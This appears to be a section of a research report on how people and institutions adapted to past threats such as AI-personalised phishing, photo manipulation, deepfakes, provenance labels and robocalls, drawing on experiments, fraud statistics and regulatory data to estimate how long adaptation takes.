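| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
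| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues give a click rate of 10.0% for the emails personalised by AI, because they divided by the number sent for that group. They conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. That probably overstates its effect, because most of the generic emails went to people the software had found nothing about online, and those people were less likely to click on anything. Among people with public information, about 7% clicked on the generic AI email and 5% on the generic human one. Compared with these figures, personalisation by AI somewhat less than doubled the click rate. This comparison includes only about 300 people for each generic email.

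The absolute rates are probably lower than most workplaces would see. The university trains its staff regularly and had told them that a phishing exercise was coming. The researchers also used small open-weight models that ran on a single graphics processor and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

Giving the AI more information didn't always get more clicks. People with the longest online profiles clicked only about half as often as people with shorter ones. They may have been more wary, but the AI also tended to turn long profiles into vaguer emails. In a survey of 180 American workers, *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) also found that wrong or vague details made people suspicious, although each extra level of personal detail raised by 28% the odds that they said they would click. What people say they would do may differ from what they do in a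 busy inbox.

A smaller experiment produced far higher click rates. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 101 volunteers, recruited mostly through universities. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with. But the volunteers had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and had stated their field of work, so they had reason to expect a relevant message from a stranger. Each group also had only about 25 people, which gives a rate of 54% a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points. The result is therefore consistent with AI matching experts or being clearly worse or better.

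Both experiments suggest that AI's main advantage is its low cost. Czybik and colleagues spent about $0.03 on each AI email, or $0.29 per click. If a person who earns $20 an hour needs seven minutes per email and gets a click rate of 24.2%, each click costs almost $10. Criminals could therefore afford to send personalised emails to ordinary employees who would previously have received generic ones.

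Filters may not catch these emails. In one test, the university's commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 it received. In another, by Heiding and colleagues, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly with no false positives, but that sample is too small to show how often the model would flag legitimate mail at an organisation that receives thousands of emails a day.

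Login defences such as hardware keys can work even when employees don't recognise a phishing email. Suppose that AI raises the share of employees who click and enter their passwords from 4% to 10%, while the share who log in with hardware keys rises from zero to 80%. If people with keys are as easy to fool as everyone else, attackers could use the stolen passwords of only 2% of employees, half as many as before. A threat model based only on how persuasive the emails were would predict that account thefts would more than double. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the university experiment, advises organisations to assume in their planning that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

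### Losses from fraud

Phishing and spoofing, in which a criminal fakes the sender's identity, were the most common complaint to the FBI in 2025, with 191,561 reports. Complaints about all internet crime passed a million for the first time, and losses rose 26% to $20.9 billion. In 2015, the FBI received 288,012 internet crime complaints, with losses of about $1.07 billion. The average loss per complaint rose from about $3,700 in 2015 to $20,699 in 2025, far more than inflation.

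These figures can't show whether people have become better at resisting phishing, because nobody knows how many attempts they rejected. The FBI's IC3, which collects the complaints, also sorts them by type of crime, so money stolen with a phished password may appear under another heading. Many of the largest losses come from crimes that don't require a stolen password. IC3 lists $8.6 billion in losses from investment fraud, compared with $3 billion from business email compromise. Investment fraudsters often spend weeks or months gaining a victim's trust, and most of the losses involve cryptocurrency, which is hard to recover.

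The FBI's report for 2025 was its first with a section on AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to the security company SOCRadar, and email compromise for just over $30 million. The true amounts are probably higher. If the split is roughly right, criminals have so far made much more from AI by persuading people to hand over their savings than by deceiving firms over email. Browser warnings and hardware keys would not stop a victim who wants to send the money.

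## How did norms about manipulated photographs develop?

News organisations and scientific journals adopted or began to enforce many of their strict rules against altering photographs after embarrassing failures. Ordinary viewers are still poor at spotting altered pictures. As with phishing, the most dependable protection has come from checks that don't rely on individual judgement. But many AI-made pictures now reach people through social media without an editor checking them, and fake sexual images do harm even when everyone knows they are fake.

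### Faked photographs before Photoshop

In the 1860s William Mumler, an engraver in Boston, began selling portraits in which a faint figure, supposedly a dead relative, appeared beside the sitter. Many Americans had lost family in the Civil War, and his business grew. He invited J. W. Black, a renowned photographer, to examine his process, and Black couldn't tell where the ghosts came from. In 1869 Mumler faced a hearing in New York for fraud and larceny, where the showman P. T. Barnum testified against him. The magistrate suspected trickery but let him go because the prosecution had not proved it. Three years later Mumler took one of his best-known pictures, which appeared to show Abraham Lincoln's ghost standing behind his widow.

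The Paris police had more success in 1875, when they raided the studio of another spirit photographer, Édouard Buguet, and found ghostly figures already exposed on his plates. Buguet confessed and went to prison for a year. Some of his customers still insisted that they had recognised their dead relatives.

By the 1920s, newspapers were printing composites for entertainment. The *New York Evening Graphic*, founded in 1924, pasted celebrities' faces onto photographs of staged scenes and called the results "composographs". Critics despised the paper, which closed in 1932.

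People had reason to doubt photographs more than a century before Photoshop went on sale in 1990. Software made convincing alterations much cheaper and let amateurs make them. A modeller who dated the threat from 1990 would miss the earlier scepticism and might wrongly conclude that Photoshop caused it.

### How news photographers got their rules

In February 1982, *National Geographic* moved the pyramids at Giza closer together in a horizontal photograph to fit it on the magazine's vertical cover. Readers were furious. Goldberg (2016), in *How We Spot Altered Pictures*, says that the magazine learned its lesson and that it is now "never OK to alter a photo". Photographers on assignment must submit raw files, which contain the unprocessed data from the camera's sensor, so that editors can compare them with the finished picture. Only digital cameras produce raw files, so the magazine must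 have adopted this check well after 1982.

The National Press Photographers Association, an American professional body, approved a statement on digital manipulation in November 1990, the year of Photoshop's release. Under the statement, journalists must not "alter the content of a photograph in any way that deceives the public". iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography* records that the association revised it in 1991 and added it to its bylaws in June 1995. This was partly proactive adaptation, since the statement refers to the challenges of emerging electronic technologies. Enforcement depended on employers because a professional association can't dismiss a newspaper's staff.

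In June 1994, *Time* put a darkened and blurred version of O.J. Simpson's police mug shot on its cover. Critics accused the magazine of making a Black murder suspect look more sinister. In Time's *To Our Readers* (1994), the editor who had chosen the cover apologised for any offence but denied any racial intent. He explained that the cover was an illustration based on the photograph, and that the same artist had made a cover of Kim Il Sung in the same way two weeks earlier. The Seattle Times' *Time Magazine Draws Fire For `Manipulated' O.J. Cover* (1994) quotes a co-editor of the rival *U.S. News & World Report* as saying that her magazine had a policy of not manipulating news photographs.

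The Simpson cover showed that many readers would hold an illustration to the standards of news photography if it looked like a photograph. Labelling such a picture as an illustration could help only if readers noticed the label. The cover doesn't seem to have led to a new written rule.

By 2003, a photographer could lose his job over a much smaller change. The *Los Angeles Times* published a front-page picture of a British soldier directing civilians in Iraq, and someone noticed that several people in the background appeared twice. The photographer, Brian Walski, admitted that he had combined two photographs, taken moments apart, to improve the composition. The newspaper's *Editor's Note* announced his dismissal under a policy that already forbade altering the content of news photographs. Some photojournalists thought that codes of ethics should mention computer manipulation specifically.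 But when *American Journalism Review* asked Walski whether a reminder would have helped, he replied that the line was very clear, so a reminder would have repeated what he already knew, as most phishing training does.

Reuters changed its procedures more extensively after August 2006, when bloggers noticed that Adnan Hajj, a freelance photographer, had thickened the smoke over Beirut in a picture of an Israeli air strike. Reuters then found a second altered picture and, according to CBS News' *More Questions About Middle East War Photos*, withdrew all 920 of Hajj's photographs from its database. Hajj said he had been trying to remove dust marks.

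During the conflict, Reuters let photographers send pictures straight to its global desk instead of through the Beirut office, to get them out faster. A threat model that relied on the agency's normal procedures would therefore have overestimated its defences in the weeks when false pictures could do the most damage. EPUK's *Reuters reveal fallout of Hajj controversy* (2007) describes how Reuters later dismissed a senior picture editor, reorganised its picture desk and required senior approval for potentially controversial images. It also banned the software tools that copy one part of a picture over another, except to remove marks left by dust on the sensor.

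Photography competitions found that many professionals still broke the rules. World Press Photo, which runs one of the most prestigious competitions, asked photographers who got close to the final in 2015 for their raw files. Time reported that it disqualified about a fifth of the entries at that stage, and iMediaEthics' *World Press Photo Entries* (2015) puts the figure at 22%, up from 8% the year before. The organisers had probably checked raw files in both years, so the checks alone don't explain the increase. Photographers may have altered more pictures, or the jury may have been stricter.

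World Press Photo responded with a new code of ethics and a computerised test for late-round entries. In 2016, it still disqualified 16% of 174 finalists (about 28 entries), according to Time's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest*. The photographers knew that experts would compare their pictures with the originals.

*Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) cites a global survey in which 25% of photojournalists admitted at least sometimes altering the content of photographs, so the temptation to improve contest entries may not fully explain the competition figures. Modellers can't assume that members of a profession follow a norm just because they all endorse it. Some disagreement about the norm also remains. Goldberg describes a picture that *National Geographic* published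 even though a contest had rejected it as overprocessed.

### Screening images in scientific journals

Photo manipulation can be measured better in science than in journalism because readers can search thousands of published papers for the same fault. Biologists often present their results as photographs of cells or of gels that separate proteins into dark bands. A researcher who copies a band or reuses a picture under a new label can make a failed experiment look successful.

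The *Journal of Cell Biology* began accepting manuscripts electronically in December 2001. In an editorial less than a year later, its managing editor warned about manipulated images and explained that handling manuscripts electronically had revealed the problem (Rossner (2002), in *Figure manipulation*). The journal started checking all images in accepted manuscripts in 2002, and its policy became a model for others, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2016).

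About a quarter of the accepted manuscripts contained an image that broke the journal's guidelines. *Now you see it; now you think you see it* (2006) reports that authors resolved most cases by sending the originals, and that the editors judged 1% of the manuscripts to be fraudulent. The Royal Society of Biology's *Focus on* adds that this 1% barely changed between 2002 and 2013. Screening seems to have caught bad images without deterring people from submitting them, although better detection could have hidden a fall in fraud. If screening didn't deter them, the journal would lose much of its protection once it stopped checking.

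For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) inspected the images in 20,621 papers from 40 journals by eye, looking for pictures that authors had reused to represent different experiments. They found such duplications in 3.8% of the papers, and at least half of these had features suggestive of deliberate manipulation. The rate varied widely between journals, with 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology* and 12.4% at the worst journal.

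Bik and colleagues concluded that the screening was effective. It probably was, but more influential journals also tended to have fewer duplications, perhaps because their authors took more care. Screening at one journal may also lead authors to submit bad papers elsewhere, and Bik and colleagues thought that journals would need to act together to prevent this. Similarly, a government can't judge a bioterrorism defence without asking which target attackers will choose next.

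Fewer than 2% of papers from before 2003 had duplicated images. The share jumped to 3.6% in 2003 and stayed at around 4% or higher. Image-editing software, which made manipulation easier, may have contributed. Researchers had also begun preparing their own figures instead of working with professional photographers, who might have noticed manipulation. Older images also had lower resolution, which could have hidden some duplications.

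Journals now use software to find duplicated images. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) tested a program called Imagetwin on its 15 journals for a year from March 2023. Imagetwin compares the images in a manuscript with each other and with a database of published images, and a specialist checks each match. In *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025) report that the program helped find duplications in 248 accepted manuscripts, which they put at 3.9%. They conclude that duplication is no more common than Bik and colleagues found.

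That conclusion depends on dividing by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts. The society screened only the 2,627 with suitable images, and 248 is 9.4% of those. Bik and colleagues also counted only papers likely to contain such images, so 9.4% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs. Even so, duplication may not have become more common, because software can find matches that people miss.

The ASM figures also give a rare measure of how much work adaptation takes. Staff spent an average of 1.5 hours resolving a problem before publication, compared with up to 10 hours afterwards. At 1.5 hours each, the 410 manuscripts with image problems of any kind would have taken about 615 hours, or roughly four months of one person's work. Most of the problems were honest mistakes, and the society withdrew only six acceptances.

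Papers that journals have already published are harder to deal with. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues set out to review animal studies of treatments for brain injury after a type of stroke. They became suspicious because hundreds of compounds seemed to work in animals but none worked in patients. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025) reports that they judged 243 of 608 papers, or 40%, problematic, nearly all because of their images. By July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of these papers and retracted 19. The other problematic papers remained in the literature, where they could mislead anyone choosing a drug to test in patients. This field was unusual, so the 40% doesn't apply to biology as a whole.

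Duplicate detection may also work less well in future. A forger who generates a new image of a gel has not copied anything, so there is no match to find. Chaturvedi and colleagues say that tools for recognising AI-generated images are not yet reliable. *SciFigDetect* (2026) found that detectors trained on scientific figures from one AI generator did poorly on figures from another. Journals could instead ask for original data, as the *Journal of Cell Biology* did, though a forger may eventually be able to generate that too.

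### Can viewers tell what is real?

Nightingale and colleagues tested how well people could spot edited photographs in two online experiments with 707 and 659 participants. They edited pictures of real scenes by, for example, removing wrinkles, adding a boat or turning a shadow the wrong way. Each person saw ten pictures, half of them edited, with no time limit. People classified 66% of the pictures correctly in the first experiment and 62% in the second, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An interest in photography made no clear difference.

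Later experiments used images and videos made by AI. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão asked 165 people to distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones. They were right only 54% of the time and improved little with repeated attempts. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, so people would probably do better with typical ones. But someone who wants to deceive people can also generate many images and use the most convincing ones.

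In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent AI generators to make videos of people speaking. They showed student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, silent five-second clips of these videos, older kinds of deepfake and real footage. Viewers in another study of deepfake videos, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), did better than these students. They were wrong about deepfakes more often than about real videos, but felt just as confident about both. The table shows how often people classified fake and real items correctly.

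| Experiment | Material | Fakes | Real items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and colleagues, first experiment | Edited photographs | 60% | 72% |
| Nightingale and colleagues, second experiment | Edited photographs | 65% | 58% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake videos | 72% | 79% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Older deepfake videos, two collections | 70–75% | 73–76% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Videos from recent generators | 53% | 76% |

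Viewers identified 53% of the fake videos and called only 24% of the real ones fake. If they had been guessing, the two rates would have been equal, so Shykula and colleagues understate the viewers' ability when they describe 53% as barely above chance. Success depended on the generator. Viewers caught about 76% of the videos from Grok Imagine but only 25% of those that a small open-source model, LTX 2.3, had made from a real first frame. They called real videos fake almost as often, so they could not tell the LTX videos from real footage.

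Training seems to help more with fake faces than with phishing. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, taught people to look for signs such as misshapen teeth, overly smooth skin and hair that merges with the face. In an experiment with 524 people, accuracy improved on faces from most of the five generators tested. Among the 342 who returned five months later, accuracy had not fallen significantly. Faces from newer generators weren't always harder to detect.

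But the participants in this experiment knew that some of the faces were fake and had no task except to find them, while the hospital employees who clicked on phishing emails were busy working. Training aimed at a specific generator also tended to help more than general advice, so lessons about one generator's mistakes may be of little use for the next.

Detection software also struggles with new kinds of fakes. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people consistently did better than automated detectors. Most of the nine detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on the new videos, although most had done well on older ones. The detectors' training data was several years old. When the researchers retrained the best detector on videos from one recent generator, it became much better at recognising videos from some of the other generators. Retraining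 on a different generator's videos barely helped, or made the detector worse. Retraining can therefore restore some accuracy, but defenders need examples from new generators and can't be sure which ones will help.

### What happens if people simply trust pictures less?

People who can't recognise a fake could still protect themselves by giving less weight to all pictures and videos, but genuine ones would then persuade them less too. Optimists about synthetic media often have this adaptation in mind, and some of them argue that persuasion will lose its force once everyone has the same tools.

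Suppose one video in 100 is fake, and viewers can tell the difference as well as those in the study of recent generators. Out of 10,000 videos, they would reject 53 of the 100 fakes, but also 2,376 of the 9,900 real ones. About 98% of the videos they called fake would be real. Outside an experiment, people would probably be less suspicious, so they would reject fewer real videos but miss more fakes.

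The edited-photograph experiments offer weak evidence of this trade-off. In the second, Nightingale and colleagues asked all participants to say where a picture might have been altered, even if they thought it was real. The share of fakes that participants caught was five percentage points higher than in the first experiment, but the share of real photographs they recognised as real was 14 points lower. The two experiments used different pictures, so the request may not have caused the change.

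An experiment that Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published in 2020 gives more direct evidence on trust in news. About 2,000 people in Britain watched versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions left more people uncertain than they fooled, and this uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. The experiment tested one brief exposure to one video, so it doesn't show how far trust falls over the years. But it suggests that people may respond to deepfakes by becoming less sure of news in general, including accurate reports.

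Knowing that a video is fake doesn't fully cancel its effect, either. In experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing and warned some of them that it was fake. The warning helped, but many people who believed the warning were still influenced by the confession when they judged the person's guilt.

Politicians can exploit general doubt by dismissing real evidence as fake, which the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. Reporters could easily show that he was wrong because thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it, but a recording with a single witness would be much harder to defend.

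Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by calling a story about a scandal misinformation, in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. The denial gained politicians some support when people read about the scandal, but had little effect when they saw video of it. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was widely available, and viewers who have since seen many realistic fakes may be more willing to accept a denial.

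Deepfakes did not have the effect on the 2024 elections that many people had feared. Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world that year. About half involved no intent to deceive, and for the rest, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Before the New Hampshire primary, a political consultant arranged calls to thousands of voters in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Biden won anyway, but the calls may still have kept some voters at home.

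These results can't show that voters had adapted. Political persuasion is difficult even with genuine material, so a fake can fail because few people would have changed their votes over any video. Deepfake generators were also much weaker in 2024 than they are now. The evidence better supports a low estimate of the damage deepfakes did in 2024 than a forecast that people will discount them in future.

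### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes can harm their victims even when nobody believes they are real. If classmates circulate a fake nude picture of a girl at their school, she may suffer humiliation and harassment even though they all know that an app made it. The harm depends much more on how many people make, share and see the image than on how many believe it, whereas in the fraud equation losses fall when fewer people believe the email. This helps to explain why Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that open models add considerable risk in this case and that there is no easy defence.

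Legislators have responded by trying to stop people from making and sharing the images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made by AI. Since May 2026, the law has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Sexual deepfakes began to spread online in late 2017, more than eight years before federal law gave victims this right.

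The removal rule is a remedy in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, because it limits the harm after someone has published an image. It can't retrieve copies people have already saved, and many viewers may see an image within 48 hours. The victim also has to find the image and ask for its removal, so she does some of the work of adapting.

Britain has gone further towards prevention. It had already made sharing sexual deepfakes illegal, and in February 2026 it brought into force a law against creating them or asking someone else to do so. The government hurried this through after users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and some children in ordinary photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and xAI restricted its image editing. The company could protect people whose photographs were on X far more quickly than prosecutors could pursue each user.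 But nobody can restrict an open-weight model in this way once someone has downloaded it.

### Labels that show where a picture came from

Because recognising fakes is difficult, some companies have tried to make real pictures easier to verify. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021. It publishes a standard for recording a picture's origin and edits.

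A camera that follows the standard calculates a short digital fingerprint of each photograph, attaches it to a record of how the picture was made, and signs the record with a secret key. Editing software can add and sign a record of each change. A viewer's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signatures, so any unrecorded change will show up. AI companies can use the same system to label synthetic pictures.

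In 2023, Leica released the first camera that attaches C2PA provenance records to its photographs, and in 2025 Google built the feature into the camera app of its Pixel 10 phones. OpenAI attaches C2PA records to the images its models generate. But viewers benefit only if platforms preserve and display the records. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded a labelled AI video to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, and its notice was easy to miss.

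A missing camera label is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when more real pictures have labels. Suppose fakes never have a valid label. If 5% of real pictures have one, a missing label multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by only 1.05. If 95% of real pictures have one, it multiplies the odds by 20. A missing label therefore gives little reason to doubt a picture until nearly everyone uses labels, although a news agency can already use them to confirm that its own photographers' pictures are genuine.

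Attackers and researchers have also found ways around such systems. Reuters was working with Canon on digital authentication in 2006, but in 2010 a Russian security company showed that it could forge the signatures of Canon's cameras. In 2025, a photographer found that a Nikon camera could be made to put a valid C2PA signature on a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and cancelled the certificates it had issued, so honest photographers lost their labels too.

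Even an unbroken signature doesn't show whether a scene was staged. In 2006, critics of the pictures from Lebanon also suspected photographers of placing children's toys in the rubble of bombed buildings. A signed raw file of such a scene would pass every technical check, and an editor would still have to ask the photographer or another witness how the toys got there.

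## How long did adaptation take, and what set the pace?

Email users waited about three or ten years for relief from spam, depending on when the count begins. The dates for phishing and altered photographs are even more debatable. A modeller who uses a duration from one of these cases therefore needs to know which events mark its start and end.

### Five dates

Five dates describe most cases well enough to compare them:

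1. Attackers can use the technology at scale.
2. People widely recognise the harm.
3. A working countermeasure exists.
4. Countermeasures protect most of those exposed.
5. Harm per person stops rising.

The response lag usually begins between the first two dates and ends at the fourth. The table gives a range wherever a date is debatable.

| | Spam | Phishing | Photo manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
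| Usable at scale | 1994–1995 | Mid-1990s to 2003 | 1860s to 1990 |
| Harm widely recognised | 1998–2003 | 2003–2005 | 1869–1982 |
| Working countermeasure | 1998–2002 | 2006–2014 | 1990–2002 |
| Most people protected | By 2005 | Late 2000s for browser warnings, unclear for login keys | Not reached |
| Harm per person stops rising | 2004–2008 | Not clearly reached | Not reached |

Only spam has a reasonably firm date in every row. About ten years passed between the first bulk-mailing software and 2004, when annoyance with spam peaked in Pew Research Center surveys. Annoyance had clearly fallen by early 2007, so relief took three years if counted from that peak.

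The shorter figure is a poor guide to how long adapting to the next threat will take. It is counted from a time when the main defence was already in wide use, since 65% of email users had a filter from their provider or employer by early 2005. A peak in complaints also cannot be recognised until complaints have begun to fall, so an observer in 2004 would have known only that annoyance had risen since the year before.

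The ranges for phishing are wide because the attacks came in two waves, first against AOL's customers and then against bank customers, and because there were two kinds of defence. Browser warnings presumably reached most people within a few years, as they updated their software, but hardware keys came much later.

Phishing did not ease when spam did. In January 2005, 35% of email users told Pew they had received an unsolicited email asking for personal financial information, and two years later the figure was 36%. Adaptation may still be incomplete. US losses from business email compromise have levelled off, but the average loss per internet crime complaint has risen steeply over the past decade.

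People recognised faked photographs as a problem before cheap editing software existed. They had already objected to spirit portraits, and to *National Geographic* moving the pyramids in a photograph, by the time Photoshop was released. Press photographers' rules and journals' image screening protect readers of the publications that use them, but not most people who see pictures on social media. There are also no good figures showing that the harm from sexual deepfakes has stopped rising.

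### Automated calls

These three cases may be a poor guide to other threats because people still use email, bank websites and photographs. If spammers overrun an online forum and its members leave, nobody surveys them ten years later about how they coped. Looking only at technologies that people kept using introduces survivorship bias, which makes adaptation seem more reliable than it is. Automated phone calls are a useful check because people did partly give up on phone calls.

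The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, opened its Do Not Call Registry in June 2003, which bars most telemarketers from calling registered numbers. According to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2017), people registered more than 10 million numbers in the first four days and about 52 million by the end of September.

The registry did little to stop callers who were willing to break the law, and cheap internet calling let them make far more calls. They could phone Americans from anywhere in the world, play a recorded message and display a false number. Complaints about these "robocalls" rose from about 63,000 a month in late 2009 to more than 375,000 a month in the 2017 fiscal year, by which time the registry held 230 million numbers. A defence that covers most people may stop working when the attackers change, so a threat that has passed the fourth date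 can return to an earlier stage.

A technical defence against false numbers came later. Congress passed a law in 2019 requiring phone companies to authenticate calls, and by May 2026 they had been deploying the technology for roughly five years, according to the *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026). *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, explains how the technology works. The caller's phone company attaches a signed record to the call, containing the caller's number and a rating of A, B or C. An A means the company vouches for the customer's identity and right to use that number. The recipient's company checks the signature and can use the rating to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

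A signature doesn't show that the caller is honest. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), by TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, reports that 1.6% of calls rated A were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of calls rated C. The rating is therefore informative, but A-rated calls are so much more common that, on these figures, they made up about four in ten signed robocalls. The ten providers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

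The FTC nonetheless receives far fewer complaints about robocalls than in the 2017 fiscal year, when it received 4.5 million. The FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) gives 1.1 million for 2024 and 1.6 million for 2025. By this measure, harm stopped rising in 2017 but rose again in 2025. The FTC attributes the long decline to its enforcement, including action against internet phone companies that carry illegal calls.

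Complaints are a weak measure of harm, though, because people may stop complaining. Between 2021 and 2024, robocall complaints to the FTC fell by 68%, but the closest category in the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), which also includes junk faxes, fell by only 28%. YouMail, which sells a call blocker, reported a total in *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) that works out to about a dozen calls per American that month. In Pew Research Center's April 2025 survey, *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*, 68% of adults said they got scam calls at least weekly.

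### The cost of not answering

Most Americans had stopped answering calls from unknown numbers before phone companies began widely signing calls. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020) surveyed 10,211 adults that July. 19% said they generally answered such calls, 67% said they didn't answer but checked for a voicemail, and 14% said they ignored the voicemail too.

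Not answering unfamiliar numbers stops every scam call from them, but it also stops the first call from a hospital, a school or a possible employer. Voicemail then works like a spam folder, and one person in seven doesn't check it. If withdrawal counts as a countermeasure, calls reached the fourth date by 2020. But withdrawal makes the phone less useful, and neither complaint figures nor fraud losses measure that.

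The harm from unanswered calls is hard to measure. Health departments in 2020 phoned people with COVID-19 to find out whom they might have infected. *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing in the US, 2020* found that two in three people with the disease either could not be reached or named no contacts. Unanswered calls were only part of the problem. *Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Contact Tracing During a Public Health Emergency* reports that in a programme in New Haven, Connecticut, 201 of 1,705 people didn't answer or call back, but the health department had no correct phone number for another 527.

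Pollsters had a similar problem, which also began before the worst of the robocalls. Keeter, Hatley and colleagues found in *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys* that response rates had levelled off after decades of decline. The decline resumed in 2017 and 2018, and Pew's Courtney Kennedy told Gizmodo that robocalls were partly responsible. Phone companies' spam warnings may also have contributed, since they can flag calls from pollsters.

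Pew did not establish why people ignore calls from unknown numbers. Some may be avoiding robocalls, while others may screen calls because of their work or daily routine. Not every missed call can be attributed to robocalls, but leaving missed calls out would greatly understate what people lost by adapting this way.

### What sped adaptation up

Inventing a defence usually took less time than spreading it. In 2012 the FTC offered $50,000 for the best way to block robocalls. It received 798 entries, and one of the winners, Nomorobo, was on sale by October 2013. Call authentication has spread slowly. In August 2026, seven years after the law, 54.8% of the calls reaching TransNexus's customers carried a signature, the highest share the company had recorded. Spam filters took three to seven years to get from a working method to most email users, depending on whether one counts from the first research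 paper or from the essay that popularised the method.

Defences spread fastest when a few firms could switch them on for everybody, as the large webmail companies did with spam filters and Google eventually did with login codes. Neither change required users to get better at recognising attacks.

Quick feedback also helped. When someone marks a message as spam, the filter gets a new example immediately. Every business day since August 2017, the FTC has released the phone numbers from consumers' complaints, and several firms told the FTC that this had helped them identify abusive calls. Feedback on a copied image in a scientific paper can take years because a reader has to notice the copy.

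Small, frequent losses also helped defenders adapt. When a filter misses a spam message, its user loses a few seconds, and its makers can correct it before the next one. Over a year they might get thousands of chances per user to improve it. Defenders who have to learn from rare, severe failures get far fewer chances.

### What slowed it down

Small losses also weaken the pressure to act, because the harm is spread across millions of people who each have little reason to pursue it. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 26% of those who had lost money to an online scam had told law enforcement, and only 16% of those who said the loss had done little or no harm to their finances. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that 15% of scam victims had reported the scam to federal law enforcement. Police and regulators therefore know about only part of the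 harm, which makes it easier to underfund the response.

Punishment has been slow even when regulators knew whom to punish. In September 2024, the FCC imposed a $6 million fine on the consultant behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. By December it had referred the case to the Justice Department, as it does when someone fails to pay. According to the FCC, the government collected no fines that year under the main law on robocalls and false caller ID.

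Some defences, such as call authentication and camera labels, work only if nearly everyone adopts them. Call authentication works only on internet-based phone networks, so a call can lose its signature if any company along the route uses older equipment. If a call crosses three networks and each has an 80% chance of preserving the signature, the call has only a 51% chance of arriving signed. TNS (2026), which sells services to phone companies, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones.

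Attackers can then concentrate on whoever is least protected. A company quoted in the FCC's proposal says that criminals start their calls wherever protections are weakest. The FCC wants to cut off phone companies that enable illegal calls and to set stricter conditions for an A rating. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCC also voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers. If these measures work, robocallers will probably look for other companies to carry their calls, much as spammers moved to hijacked computers when blocklists began to stop them.

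### How far four cases can support an estimate

Including automated calls reduces the survivorship bias but doesn't remove it. People still use phones, and the threat lasted long enough for surveys and regulators to record it. A threat that did most of its damage before anyone could respond would have no fourth date and might never appear in a comparison like this one.

Four cases would be too few to show how often adaptation succeeds or how long it takes, even if they had been picked at random. If half of all threats defeated every attempt to adapt, four randomly chosen cases would still all be successes one time in 16. If the four had all completed the process, a fifth case from the same population would have a one in five chance of taking longer than any of them. Only spam has clearly reached all five dates, so the ten-year figure for the whole process comes from a single case.

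The four cases also overlap, since all involve deceptive or unwanted messages and pictures, most of the evidence is American, and some of the same companies supplied the defences. People in other countries may adapt differently. YouGov found that 13% of Americans often answered calls from numbers they didn't recognise, compared with 32% in India. Some of that gap may reflect how people use phones rather than how much fraud they face.

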